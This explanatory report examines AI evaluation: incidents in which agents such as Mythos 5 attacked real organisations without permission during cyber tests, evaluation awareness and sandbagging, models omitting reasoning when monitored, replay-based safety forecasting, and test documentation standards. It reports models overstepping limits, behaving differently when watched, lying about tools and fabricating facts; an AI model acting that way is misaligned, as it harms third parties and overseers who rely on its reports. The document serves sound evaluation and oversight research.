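Other testers had similar accidents. CNN reported in August 2026 that a Meta model had hacked another company during testing, and *The Indian Express* reported in September that Google's Gemini had entered three companies' systems. AISI also had an incident, although nothing was misconfigured. It tests with some safety filters disabled and with access to the open internet, according to its *Incident Report*. On 28 July it noticed unusual data leaving its systems. In 10 of 122 runs, agents had acted against real people or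 organisations without permission, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing*. Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. Out-Law, a legal news service, reports that AISI had not explicitly told the agents what they were forbidden to do online.

These cases suggest some fairly easy precautions. Testers should try every route out of an environment before a run and monitor its network traffic during the run. The Anthropic runs lasted between 10 and 34 hours, so an alarm would have left plenty of time to intervene. Instructions should list the systems that are in scope, and a model that can't finish its task should have a way to stop. A developer also has to hold outside vendors to the same standard as its own laboratories, because a model without safeguards is equally capable in either place.

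Monitoring a model's stated reasoning is not enough to catch dangerous behaviour. Anthropic found that one set of its new monitors would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because they treated the model's claim that everything was simulated as true. Monitors that block dangerous actions as they happen reliably caught the same behaviour.

Searching old transcripts can also miss incidents. Anthropic's first search missed a group of runs with internet access, including the one that contained the fourth incident. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of an internet connection and had Claude review the 9.2 million flagged. It found no other case as severe.

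Sealing the test environment off from the internet would have prevented the Anthropic incidents, and Anthropic agrees. But it would also make some tests less informative, because a real attacker's agent can use the whole internet. AISI deliberately gave its agents internet access to find out what they could do with it.

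## Does a model behave in tests as it will in use?

A test can be realistic in one respect, such as open internet access, and still be a poor guide to what a model does after release. One main reason is that test prompts differ from real ones, because testers write or choose prompts likely to cause trouble. The other is that a model may recognise a test and act differently. Adding more test items of the same kind doesn't solve either problem.

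### How recognition biases a result

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is probably being tested. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, the blogger cheema (2026) distinguishes it from evaluation invariance, the extent to which a model behaves the same whether or not it believes it is being tested. A highly aware model can still be fully invariant, in which case its test results are as informative as if it had not noticed the test.

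Researchers often say a model is sandbagging when it deliberately does worse on a test than it could. Sandbagging is mainly a problem for capability evaluations. Suppose a model can solve 70% of a set of hacking challenges but deliberately fails half of the ones it can solve. It scores 35%, and its developer may conclude that the model falls below a danger threshold.

In a propensity evaluation, awareness can bias the result in either direction. Let $a$ be the share of test runs in which the model suspects a test, $p_s$ its rate of misbehaviour when it suspects one, and $p_n$ its rate when it doesn't. The measured rate is

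$$R_{\text{test}} = a\,p_s + (1-a)\,p_n.$$

A model might suspect a test in 96% of runs and misbehave in 5% of the runs where it suspects nothing. If suspicion cuts its rate of misbehaviour to 1%, the test measures a rate of about 1.2%, roughly a quarter of the rate in unsuspecting runs. If suspicion raises the rate to 20%, because the model assumes that nobody can get hurt, the test measures about 19%. If suspicion changes nothing, the test measures 5%. A developer can't tell from $a$ alone which case applies.

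### How often models suspect a test

The value of $a$ can now be very high. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2 December 2026) reports that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model acts as its developers and users intend. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading it, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the same findings.

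Other figures are lower, partly because they measure something else. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* cites Anthropic's finding that an earlier model, Mythos Preview, privately considered that it might be in a test in about 29% of transcripts. For Mythos 5.2, Anthropic used tools that read a model's internal activity, and a second model scored each transcript from 1 to 10, with 6 or more meaning that awareness of a test appeared to shape a concrete choice. cheema reports that 43% of Mythos 5.2's audit transcripts scored that high, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. The share appears to be rising, but these four figures can't be compared with AISI's 96%, because a model can consider that it is in a test without acting on it.

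There is much less evidence of deliberate underperformance. AISI's trends report of December 2025 found that models could underperform deliberately when prompted, but found no evidence that they tried to spontaneously, according to the law firm CMS's *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026). Models have changed a good deal since then. AISI has also used an auditing game to compare ten ways of detecting underperformance.

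Most measurements of awareness rely on the reasoning a model writes before it answers (its chain of thought), but that reasoning is becoming less dependable as evidence. AISI found that recent models are better than older ones at leaving specified content out of their written reasoning when told to, though they struggle to do so over tens of thousands of words. 凤凰网 reports that OpenAI's agents wrote noticeably less reasoning once they were aware of being monitored. A transcript that never mentions a test is therefore weak evidence that the model was unaware of being tested.

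### Whether suspicion changes behaviour

In some runs of a test, the model suspects it is being tested, and in others it doesn't. Comparing the two groups can mislead, because an artificial scenario is more likely to make the model suspicious and may also affect its behaviour in other ways. A better comparison keeps the scenario the same and changes only what the model has been told.

In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), the blogger peralice gave models a task that offered an obvious way to cheat. In half the runs, the prompt began with an extra line describing the environment as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The line cut Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%, but Fable 5.1's only from 57% to 53%. On peralice's wider set of such traps, Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of runs and Opus 5.5 in about 30%, which made Fable 5.2 look much more honest.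 But Fable 5.2 then exploited the scoring of an ordinary programming task that wasn't designed as a trap. The results come from a couple of days' work, and peralice calls them very tentative.

OpenAI tested more models and got a different result. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) examines long tasks in which an agent meets a warning, a restriction or an obstacle and has to decide what to do. All six models made the right decision less often in the tests than in comparable real use. Telling an agent that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference. Telling it the evaluation's purpose had a large effect on performance, and the direction depended on whether the stated purpose was correct. The gap between tests and real use was widest for the models that most often misstated the purpose.

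The two results may be compatible. Peralice's extra line described the benchmark as measuring behaviour, which comes close to stating its purpose. If so, a model's behaviour depends on what it infers the testers are looking for. An agent that mistakes a safety test for a test of persistence may push past a warning that it would heed in real use, which would make it look more dangerous than it is.

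Some bad behaviour in tests carries over to real use, whatever the model believed about its situation. In the AISI incident of July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 acted against real people and organisations in nine of its 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026) recreated the situation in a simulation. Mythos 5 frequently reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies behaved similarly, though less markedly.

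Järviniemi and colleagues therefore advise testers to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. Good behaviour is harder to interpret, because better training and better recognition of tests would produce the same improvement in the score. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model they tested, but disagree about why newer models behaved better.

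### Replaying real conversations

One response is to make written tests look more natural, and another is to replace them with real past conversations. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, an OpenAI paper by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), describes a method that runs an unreleased model on such conversations and counts how often it misbehaves.

Suppose somebody asked GPT-5.2 for a diet plan and, three messages later, asked whether they could stop taking their tablets. The simulation deletes GPT-5.2's answer to that last question and has the unreleased GPT-5.4 write its own. The full procedure has five steps:

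1. Draw a uniform random sample of user messages from recent conversations with the current model. Keep each conversation up to that message and discard the rest.
2. Have the new model write the next reply, in an environment as close as possible to the real product.
3. Run an automated audit of the replies to look for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has seen before.
4. Add any new kinds to the list, then fix the instructions for the model that grades each one. The share of replies it flags is the forecast for that category.
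5. After release, apply the same graders to real traffic. Check whether the list missed anything important, whether each rate moved in the forecast direction, and how close the forecast was.

The simulation covers only one reply per conversation, so it can't capture how a user and a new model adapt to each other over many turns. In early experiments, simulating more turns didn't meaningfully improve the forecasts.

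Testing a model on prompts from real conversations addresses both gaps. The prompts are a fair sample of what people ask, so testers don't have to guess which situations matter, and they contain few signs that the model is being tested.

Williams and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, covering the reasoning versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. All came from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve models, with identifying details removed. The sample excludes conversations with attached files and any use by business customers, OpenAI staff or outside software, so its rates don't describe those uses.

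The team tracked 20 categories of misbehaviour. Eleven concern content, such as harassment, extremism or encouraging a user's delusions. The other nine concern conduct, such as inventing facts, lying about the output of a tool, or claiming to work in the background. A GPT-5 grader labelled each reply.

### Two simpler forecasts

A forecast is only useful if it beats those that are easier to produce, so the team compared the simulation with two easier forecasts. One assumed that every rate would stay the same as for the previous model.

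The other used OpenAI's "Challenging Prompts", real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. They cover nine of the content categories. For each category, the team took the share $x$ of unsafe answers to the difficult prompts and the real rate $q$ after release, and fitted a line to the three earlier models,

$$\log q = \alpha \log x + \beta,$$

then read off the forecast for GPT-5.4. Three points are very few for fitting a line. In the extremism category, all three models had given no unsafe answers at all.

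### What the simulation got right

In the nine content categories, 13 real rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between one model and the next. The simulation correctly predicted the direction of 12 of these changes (92%), and the difficult prompts correctly predicted 7 (54%). Across all 20 categories, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of 84% of changes of that size.

From GPT-5 to GPT-5.1, the share of unsafe answers to difficult prompts about violent wrongdoing rose from 1.8% to 4.1%, which suggested that the new model was more dangerous. A simulation forecast that the rate of such answers in real use would fall, and it did, from 35.2 to 19.7 per 100,000 replies. A test built from prompts that an old model failed on measures how a new model handles those prompts, which may be unlike most of what users send.

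The margin of 92% to 54% is less decisive than it looks. Three of the six errors from the difficult prompts were on extremism, where every model scored 0% on those prompts, so they couldn't predict a direction of change. Without those three cases, the simulation leads by 9 of 10 to 7 of 10. When small changes are also counted, the simulation is right in 20 of 27 cases and the difficult prompts in 16.

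The simulation also forecast how often each misbehaviour would happen, which can't be read directly from a score on difficult prompts. Most forecasts were within a factor of two to five of the real rate.

| Misbehaviour, per 100,000 replies | GPT-5.2, real rate | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
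| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Concealing uncertainty | 244.0 | 339.0 | 246.8 |
| Fabricating facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| "Calculator hacking" | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The forecast for lying about tools is impressive because the rate tripled and the simulation still predicted the new value to within 5%. A developer with that forecast before release could have delayed the model or retrained it.

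The audit for new misbehaviour has found one real example, calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as though it had searched for something. The behaviour first appeared with GPT-5.1, and the audit detected it when the team later simulated that release. For GPT-5.4, the team predicted no new kind of misbehaviour above about 3 in 100,000 replies, and an audit of some 700,000 real conversations found none. That conclusion assumes the audit detects anything that occurs at least ten times in the sample. Williams and colleagues describe the evidence for the audit's sensitivity as limited because it comes from one fairly common behaviour.

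### Awareness in simulated and ordinary tests

The team used three measures of test awareness to see whether replayed conversations look like tests. A separate copy of GPT-5.2 read each transcript and judged whether it came from a test or real use. Monitors searched GPT-5.2's reasoning for statements that the model was in an alignment test, and also for "metagaming", or reasoning about how its overseers would judge it.

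| Measure | Traditional tests | Real conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Detector labels the transcript a test | 98.9–100% | 5.38% |
| Model reasons about its overseers | 0.84–76.0% | 0.12% |
| Model states that it is in an alignment test | 1.20–26.80% (alignment tests only) | 0.018% |

The simulated conversations were within a factor of 2.6 of the real ones on all three measures. The traditional tests included alignment tests, programming benchmarks and a mathematics competition. The detector flagged nearly all of them as tests, mostly from obvious signs such as exam-style questions or a request to save the answer in a file called solution.py. The real conversations it wrongly flagged were mostly from people trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

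The top row shows what GPT-5.2 can recognise when asked, which is different from what it recognises unprompted. In the alignment tests, it stated at most about a quarter of the time that it was being tested.

The comparison also favoured the simulation, because GPT-5.2 was continuing conversations it had begun itself. In a real forecast, the new model reads earlier replies that another model wrote. A more perceptive model might notice the change of style, and this experiment couldn't test for that.

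### What the simulation got wrong

Before examining the GPT-5.4 results, the team registered its main hypothesis, that the simulation would forecast rates better than the assumption of no change. It did not. For each category, the team scored a forecast rate $p$ by how improbable it made the real result of $K$ flagged replies in $N$:

$$-\frac{1}{N}\bigl[K\log p + (N-K)\log(1-p)\bigr].$$

The simulation scored better (lower) in 11 of 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse (one-sided p = 0.66).

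Many rates barely changed between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. For those, the previous rate was already a nearly correct forecast, and the simulation's own errors made it hard for the simulation to do better. The simulation came closer than the previous rate in 3 of the 9 categories where the rate changed by a factor of less than 1.5, and in 8 of the 11 where it changed more. But a developer doesn't know in advance which rates will change, so they can't use the simulation only where it works best.

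The same problem affects the paper's most favourable statistic, a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale between forecast and real rates over 60 pairs of category and release. Some misbehaviours are always a hundred times as common as others, so any sensible forecast will correlate strongly with the real rates. In the published GPT-5.4 figures, the simulation's forecasts have a correlation of about 0.88 with the real rates, and using GPT-5.2's rates as the forecast gives about 0.87.

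The largest error was for calculator hacking. The simulation forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. The simulation had predicted a steep fall in this behaviour, but it tripled. Williams and colleagues accept that errors of this size limit how far anyone can rely on the current method.

The team registered its first forecasts on 6 March 2026, before GPT-5.4's release. It then improved the simulation and registered new forecasts on 20 April, after the release but a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. The forecasts in the paper are the later ones. The original forecasts did not significantly beat either alternative (p = 0.64 against no change, p = 0.13 against the difficult prompts). In the final analysis, the simulation beat the difficult prompts on rates (p = 0.047), in 6 of 9 categories. However, the team had by then corrected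 mistakes in both comparisons after seeing the outcomes, and it says this result shouldn't count as confirmatory.

### Environment and traffic

A forecast can be wrong because the simulated product differs from the real one, or because people ask the new model different things. The team separated the two by having GPT-5.4 also continue conversations from its own release. Write $r(5.4)$ for its real rate, and $r(5.4 \to 5.2)$ for its simulated rate on conversations that began with GPT-5.2. Then

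$$\frac{r(5.4)}{r(5.4 \to 5.2)} = \frac{r(5.4)}{r(5.4 \to 5.4)} \times \frac{r(5.4 \to 5.4)}{r(5.4 \to 5.2)}.$$

The left side is the total error. The middle fraction compares real and simulated replies to the same traffic, so it isolates the effect of the environment. The last fraction compares two sets of traffic in the same simulation. These two errors can offset each other, for example when the simulation halves a rate and the older traffic doubles it.

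The test environment caused most of the biggest errors, including the one for calculator hacking. With a perfect copy of the product, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. This is encouraging because engineers can improve a copy of a product more easily than they can predict what people will ask. The team suspects the main fault was a difference between the software that generated the simulated replies and the software behind ChatGPT, and has since fixed it.

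Changes in traffic still matter. For the typical category, the rate varied more from week to week under one model than between successive models. Updates to ChatGPT's standing instructions may explain some of this variation, but it suggests that developers should sample the most recent weeks rather than a whole season as the team did.

### Simulating an agent's tools

A chatbot's reply depends mainly on the conversation, but an agent may make hundreds of tool calls whose results depend on files, websites and databases that have changed since the original session. Letting an unreleased model act on the live systems would risk the harm the test is meant to forecast, as the break-ins during cybersecurity tests showed.

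Williams and colleagues used a second language model to play the part of the tools. When the agent runs a command, this simulator writes a plausible result. They tried it on about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI's staff used Codex, the company's coding agent, and gave the simulator four aids:

- the original session, so that an identical command gets an identical result, including any failure
- a copy of the code as it stood at the time, in which the simulator can run commands
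- a searchable collection of tool calls and responses from other sessions
- read-only access to network services

To check realism, they showed GPT-5.4 a real ending and a simulated one for the same session and asked which was real. It chose the simulated one 11.6% of the time without the aids and 49.5% of the time with all four, close to the 50% expected from guessing. However, GPT-5.4 was also the simulator, and a stronger judge might notice differences that it can't.

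When GPT-5.4 replayed its own sessions with simulated tools, it misbehaved at rates similar to those in the original sessions. Predicting a new model's behaviour this way is harder, because the new model may take a different route through the task. The original session is then of little help, and the simulator has to generate more of the tool output itself.

### What old conversations can't contain

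A million replayed conversations are too few to reliably detect very rare failures. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in the sample. Even if the sample contains no failures, the rule of three can't rule out a failure rate of up to about 3 in a million. Williams and colleagues suggest oversampling the conversations most likely to go wrong and then correcting the estimate for the oversampling, much as other researchers do when they estimate rare failures.

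Oversampling doesn't help with dangers that come from new abilities, because old conversations contain few requests for things the old model couldn't do. The four releases in the study were fairly similar models in the same product, and the team warns against treating the results as evidence about a sudden jump in capability. Developers still need capability evaluations and red teaming to look for dangers from new abilities.

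The method also depends on its graders, who must judge intent in several of the 20 categories. For instance, a model fabricates a fact when it presents something as true although its reasoning indicates otherwise, so a grader has to see honest reasoning to identify the fabrication. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the technical report behind AISI's December findings, that many of the properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than they expected. If models write down less of their reasoning, a forecast and the later check on it could agree because both missed the same misbehaviour.

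### Who has the conversations

Only a company with a popular product has the private logs that the best version of the method needs. A new developer has none, and a developer that releases open weights often can't see what people do with them. A business that builds on somebody else's model is in a better position than either. The pharmacy chain could replay its stored conversations through each new version of its chatbot, and for its purposes they would be a better sample than OpenAI's.

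Outside researchers can use public conversations instead. Williams and colleagues tried WildChat, a set of chats collected in 2023 and 2024 from volunteers who let researchers publish them in exchange for free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 each write a final reply to 100,000 of these conversations. Forecasts based on the replies were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private data. The forecasts were right about which of two models would behave better in a category 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

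Outsiders usually can't see a model's reasoning either. Without the reasoning, the average error in the nine conduct categories rose from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1, a difference that could be due to chance. An outside group could therefore get a rough idea of which problems are common in a chatbot. WildChat is less useful for agents, and because it consists of old ChatGPT conversations, it may work better for OpenAI's models than for other companies'.

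Developers can also give outsiders more access. AISI has tested pre-release Claude models in simulations of work inside an AI company, to see whether they would sabotage safety research. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, published by the non-profit Transluce in November 2026, describes a plan for Transluce staff to spend six weeks at OpenAI's offices examining how well OpenAI's alignment tests capture deception and similar behaviour. A developer that keeps its logs private could still publish its forecasts before each release and the measured rates afterwards. Readers could then see how often the forecasts were wrong, though they would have to trust the developer's graders for both numbers.

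## What has to be recorded about a test?

Readers can compare a developer's forecast with the real rate after release only if both numbers are based on the same graders and definitions. To check this, they need a written record of how each test ran.

Even a simple exam-style benchmark needs such a record. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of LLaMA 65B, an early open model from Meta, which has published scores of both 63.7 and 48.8 on MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions. The difference came from the evaluation harness, the program that puts the questions to a model and scores its answers. A rival model that scored 55 with the harness that gave LLaMA 48.8 would look weaker than LLaMA if its score were compared with the 63.7, even though it did better on the same harness.

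Two programs can also use the same name for different metrics. Llama-2-7B has a perplexity of 5.47 on a standard collection of Wikipedia text if the program divides the total prediction error by the number of tokens (the pieces of words that a model reads), and 8.79 if it divides the same total by the number of words.

Batzner and colleagues also tried to repeat published results by rerunning three models on fourteen benchmarks from the HELM suite and comparing the scores item by item. On one benchmark, the rerun followed the same procedure as the official run but used different examples, because the data-processing software had changed the order of the rows. On another, the official answers from Pythia, a family of open models, were empty and had scored zero, while the rerun produced real answers with low scores. The team could find these faults only because HELM had published the individual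 answers as well as the averages.

### From datasheets to system cards

Standard documentation for machine learning began with data in 2018, when Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed datasheets for datasets, modelled on the sheets that come with electronic components. A datasheet records a dataset's purpose, contents, collection method and suitable uses. The following year, Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed model cards, short documents that state a model's intended use, the data and metrics used to test it, and its results for different groups of people.

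A model's intended use determines most of the other contents of its model card. The makers of a smile detector know its task, so they can choose a metric and list the groups for whom it might fail. The intended use of many foundation models, "helping people with text", is too broad to determine either. A card for the model alone also leaves out the instructions, filters and tools that shape what users see.

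Developers therefore moved to system cards, such as the one OpenAI published with GPT-4 in 2023. These describe safety tests and safeguards as well as the model, and their format is much less fixed. Standards bodies have not yet standardized them. In *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation*, a NIST draft, Amironesei and Dunietz (2026) provide templates for datasets and models but not for whole systems, because they consider documentation practices for systems less mature.

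### What goes wrong when an item is missing

A record should first identify the model. In *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) include its name, version and whether anyone has fine-tuned it. Developers often test an earlier version than the one they release. They may also test it with or without safeguards, and if the record omits which, readers can't tell a lack of ability from a refusal.

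The record also needs the conditions in which the model ran. These include the system prompt, which can change how the model handles a harmful request, and settings such as the limit on answer length, which left some runs empty in Epoch AI's pilot experiment.

Tools and scaffolds can have even larger effects, as they did for GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3. If a report doesn't name the scaffold, readers can't make up for it with a standard adjustment, because the effect depends on the model. On CORE-Bench Hard, a benchmark for agents, Batzner and colleagues found that switching from one scaffold to another substantially raised accuracy for one version of Claude Opus and lowered it for another. The record should also include the computing budget, for a similar reason. On another benchmark, GPT-5.4 reached the same accuracy with two scaffolds, but one cost less and was faster on average.

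A benchmark may have several versions under one name. The Virology Capabilities Test has a version in which the model picks one right answer and a harder one in which it must find all the right answers. OpenAI reported that its o3 scored 59% on the easier version, the same as the older o1, which suggested no progress. When the test's makers ran the harder version, o3 scored 44% and o1 35%. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) use this case in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* to argue that reports should explain how the choice of version could affect the result. OpenAI had stated which version it used, so readers could at least trace the discrepancy.

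Readers need the number of items and attempts to calculate a margin of error and to tell a typical result from the best of 50 tries. They also need to know which items the tester excluded, because exclusions can change a score a good deal. Suppose a model gets 70 items right and 20 wrong, and the software crashes on the other 10. The score is 70% if crashes count as failures and 78% if the tester drops them.

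For open-ended answers, the record should name the grader and give its measured error rate. A grader from the same family as the tested model may favour it, so Carro and colleagues advise against using one. The record should also describe any check for contamination. If the record omits this, readers can't tell whether the tester found no copies of the test items or never looked for them.

Readers also need to know how uncertain the result is. They need the tester's name to judge whether the tester had an interest in the result. The record should include the date because a supplier may change a rented model without changing its name. It should also state what access the tester had, since "we found no deception" is weaker evidence from someone who couldn't see the model's reasoning.

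Finally, the record must include the pass mark and the date the tester set it. If Epstein had not recorded both dates, readers would not know that AusClinBench's pass mark changed after the results came in.

Testers often adjust prompts or scoring rules as they go. The International Network's guide to automated evaluation recommends documenting each change, the reason for it, and its effect on the results.

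### A complete record

The following record is invented, including the model and all the numbers. It describes a test of the pharmacy chain's chatbot.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | The chatbot answers at least 90% of customers' questions about over-the-counter medicines correctly and safely |
| Model | ExampleLM 4, fixed version of 14 September 2026, rented from its developer, with no fine-tuning |
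| System instructions | Version 12, with the full text attached |
| Settings | Temperature 0.7, medium reasoning effort, answers of up to 800 tokens, all as in the product |
| Tools and scaffold | Chat software 3.1, search of medicine leaflets, a copy of the stock database from 1 October, supplier's safety filter on |
| Computing budget | Up to 6 tool calls and 60 seconds per answer |
| Test set | Customer Questions, version 2: 600 questions drawn at random from those that customers asked between January and June 2026 |
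| Attempts | 3 per question, each in a new conversation |
| Exclusions | 12 questions, removed before the first run because two pharmacists disagreed about the answer. The 9 answers that timed out count as failures |
| Grader | OtherLM 2, version of 3 August 2026, with the scoring rules attached |
| Grader's error | On 200 random answers, it passed 190 and pharmacists passed 184. It wrongly passed 8 and wrongly failed 2 |
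| Contamination check | The company has never published the questions, and its contract bars the supplier from training on them. Nobody searched the training data |
| Result | The grader passed 1,676 of 1,764 answers (95.0%). After correction for its errors, the pass rate is 92.0% |
| Uncertainty | 95% interval of about 89% to 95%, allowing for repeated questions and the grader's errors |
| Tester and dates | The chain's own quality team, 5–7 October 2026 |
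| Access | Answers and tool logs, but not the model's parameters, training data or full reasoning |
| Pass mark | The whole interval must be above 90%. Fixed on 21 September 2026 |
| Changes | One clarification of the scoring rules, after a trial on 20 other questions and before the main test |
| Verdict | Undecided |

If the team had recorded only the grader's verdicts, the chatbot would have passed. With 588 questions and a standard deviation of 0.18 between the questions' average scores, the interval around 95.0% runs from 93.6% to 96.5%, well above the pass mark. The 200 answers that pharmacists marked lower the estimate by 3 points. They also widen the interval, because a sample of that size gives only a rough estimate of the grader's errors. The team can see from this record that a sensible next step is to have pharmacists mark more of the existing answers.

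The entry on contamination is weak, and readers can see from it that nobody has ruled out the possibility that the supplier trained on the company's questions anyway. The record also identifies which versions of the model and the instructions were tested, so a later team can't apply the verdict to a different version of either without noticing.

### Standards for reporting

*EvalCards* (2025) draws a lesson from chemistry, which lacked common standards until the Karlsruhe Congress of 1860. AI testing now has several competing proposals for recording standards. They differ mainly in who will read the record and how much the tester must fill in.

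*STREAM (ChemBio)*, by McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), is a standard for reporting benchmark tests of chemical and biological capabilities. It has 28 criteria in six groups, which range from the threat a test addresses to the interpretation of its results. A reviewer gives a report one point for each criterion it fully satisfies and half a point for each it partly satisfies. For example, a report earns half a point on thresholds if it states whether the score could be strong evidence that the model has or lacks the ability. To earn the full point, it must also give the score ranges that would show this, briefly justify them, and state whether the developer set them before or after the test.

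STREAM counts only what is in the report itself, so a developer gets no credit for a comparison with human experts that appears only in the benchmark's original paper. It also grades only the reporting, so a high score doesn't mean that a model is safe. A developer who frankly describes a badly designed test can get full marks, which is defensible because readers can then see the flaws.

Every Eval Ever is a format for computers to read. Each test run gets a file with up to five blocks of information:

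1. Who produced the result, and whether they developed the model.
2. Which model they tested and how they reached it, for instance through a particular hosting service.
3. The settings, with unknown ones marked as missing instead of filled with a default.
4. The scores, with the range of each metric and whether higher is better.
5. Optionally, the individual questions and answers.

The database's designers accept incomplete records because requiring complete ones would exclude most existing results. When two results conflict, the database keeps both. By May 2026 it held more than 200,000 results.

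*EVALUATION CARDS* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool, built on this database, that combines test results with benchmark descriptions and flags gaps. The tool also distinguishes between scores that share a label. For example, it shows that GPT-5's claimed score of 0.994 on MATH is its accuracy on the advanced part of MATH-500, as reported by the testing company Artificial Analysis. Policymakers can choose a plain-language view, which replaces a list of missing settings with a statement that nobody documented how the tester prompted the model.

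Both NIST drafts are voluntary. AI 800-2, whose last part covers reporting, is mainly for technical staff who run tests. Amironesei and Dunietz's templates are for a broader public, but the only field they require for a model is its identification. Information about evaluation is optional, so a document could conform without mentioning any tests. Anyone can write a stricter "profile" for a particular area, such as medicine, that makes this information compulsory.

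The European Union's Code of Practice, which developers of general-purpose models can follow to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, includes two documents with different readers. One is the Model Documentation Form. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), a developer fills it in before putting a model on the European market and keeps it for at least ten years. The EU's AI Office and companies that build on the model can request the form, and those companies should normally receive it within 14 days. It covers licensing, the model's identity and design, intended uses, training data and energy use. The overview lists no category for test results, so the pharmacy chain could learn from the form what the model is meant for but would have to look elsewhere for evidence that it works.

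The second document, the Safety and Security Model Report, covers models that may pose systemic risks. The developer submits it before release and describes the risks, the safeguards and any external evaluations. The public may see only a summary. The International Network notes that the Code also requires these developers' model evaluations to be reproducible. Reproducing an evaluation is hard without most of the items in the pharmacy record.

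### What developers disclose

Reed and colleagues used STREAM to grade the spring 2025 reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. For most tests, two of the three researchers graded the report independently, and all three then discussed the disagreements. They also sent their judgements to the companies for comment.

| Report | Criteria at least partly satisfied, for the best-reported test |
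|---|---|
| o3 | 11 of 20 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 11 of 23 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5 of 19 |

The companies left out different things. Of the 23 criteria in the overall tally, 16 were partly satisfied by at least one report and eight were fully satisfied by at least one, so each company could improve by copying the others. No report gave an example question, a full account of elicitation, or specific conditions that would prove its conclusions about the model's abilities wrong.

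Google compared Gemini's scores only with those of earlier Gemini models, not with those of human experts, so readers could see progress but not how worrying the scores were. When Reed and colleagues added published scores for human experts, Gemini was ahead of the experts on three of the six tests and plausibly level with them on the others. The comparison is imperfect because the experts had taken a harder version of one test.

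These reports predate STREAM and are now old, so the grades are weak evidence of the companies' current practice. But the grades probably made the industry look better than it was at the time, because Reed and colleagues chose reports with unusually detailed documentation, and some other companies had published too little to grade.

Reuel and colleagues examined a much larger collection of about 102,000 results from 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks. They checked whether each combination of model, benchmark and metric included the minimum information needed to rerun the test, which for an ordinary benchmark is only the temperature and the maximum answer length. They found that 96.5% of the combinations lacked at least one required field. For tests of agents, the minimum also includes the evaluation's plan and limits, and no record included either.

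For 180 pairs of model and benchmark that both developers and outside testers had reported, the developers' records contained none of the basic settings, while the outside testers' records contained 16.6% on average. For 98.2% of all pairs, only one party had reported a score. Of 181 groups of comparable scores from several organisations, 94 contained scores that differed by more than the team's 5% threshold. Some of those differences may be due to chance, because the threshold doesn't account for sampling error.

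The 96.5% figure may overstate how much developers withhold. Many of the results came from leaderboards, and the database may be missing settings that developers published in long reports. Even so, a buyer comparing models on a leaderboard still sees the scores without the test conditions.

### Reasons for withholding

Developers have some good reasons to leave things out. An example from a weapons test could reveal a dangerous technique. Details of a scaffold or a training method may help competitors, and published questions may end up in later models' training data. Amironesei and Dunietz add that records can expose private information about people in a dataset, and that writing them takes staff time and can delay a release.

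These reasons apply to only part of the record. Publishing a test's date, temperature setting, number of questions, margin of error and pass mark neither helps anyone make a weapon nor reveals the questions. When McCaslin and colleagues wrote sample answers, they found that a few sentences were enough for many of their criteria.

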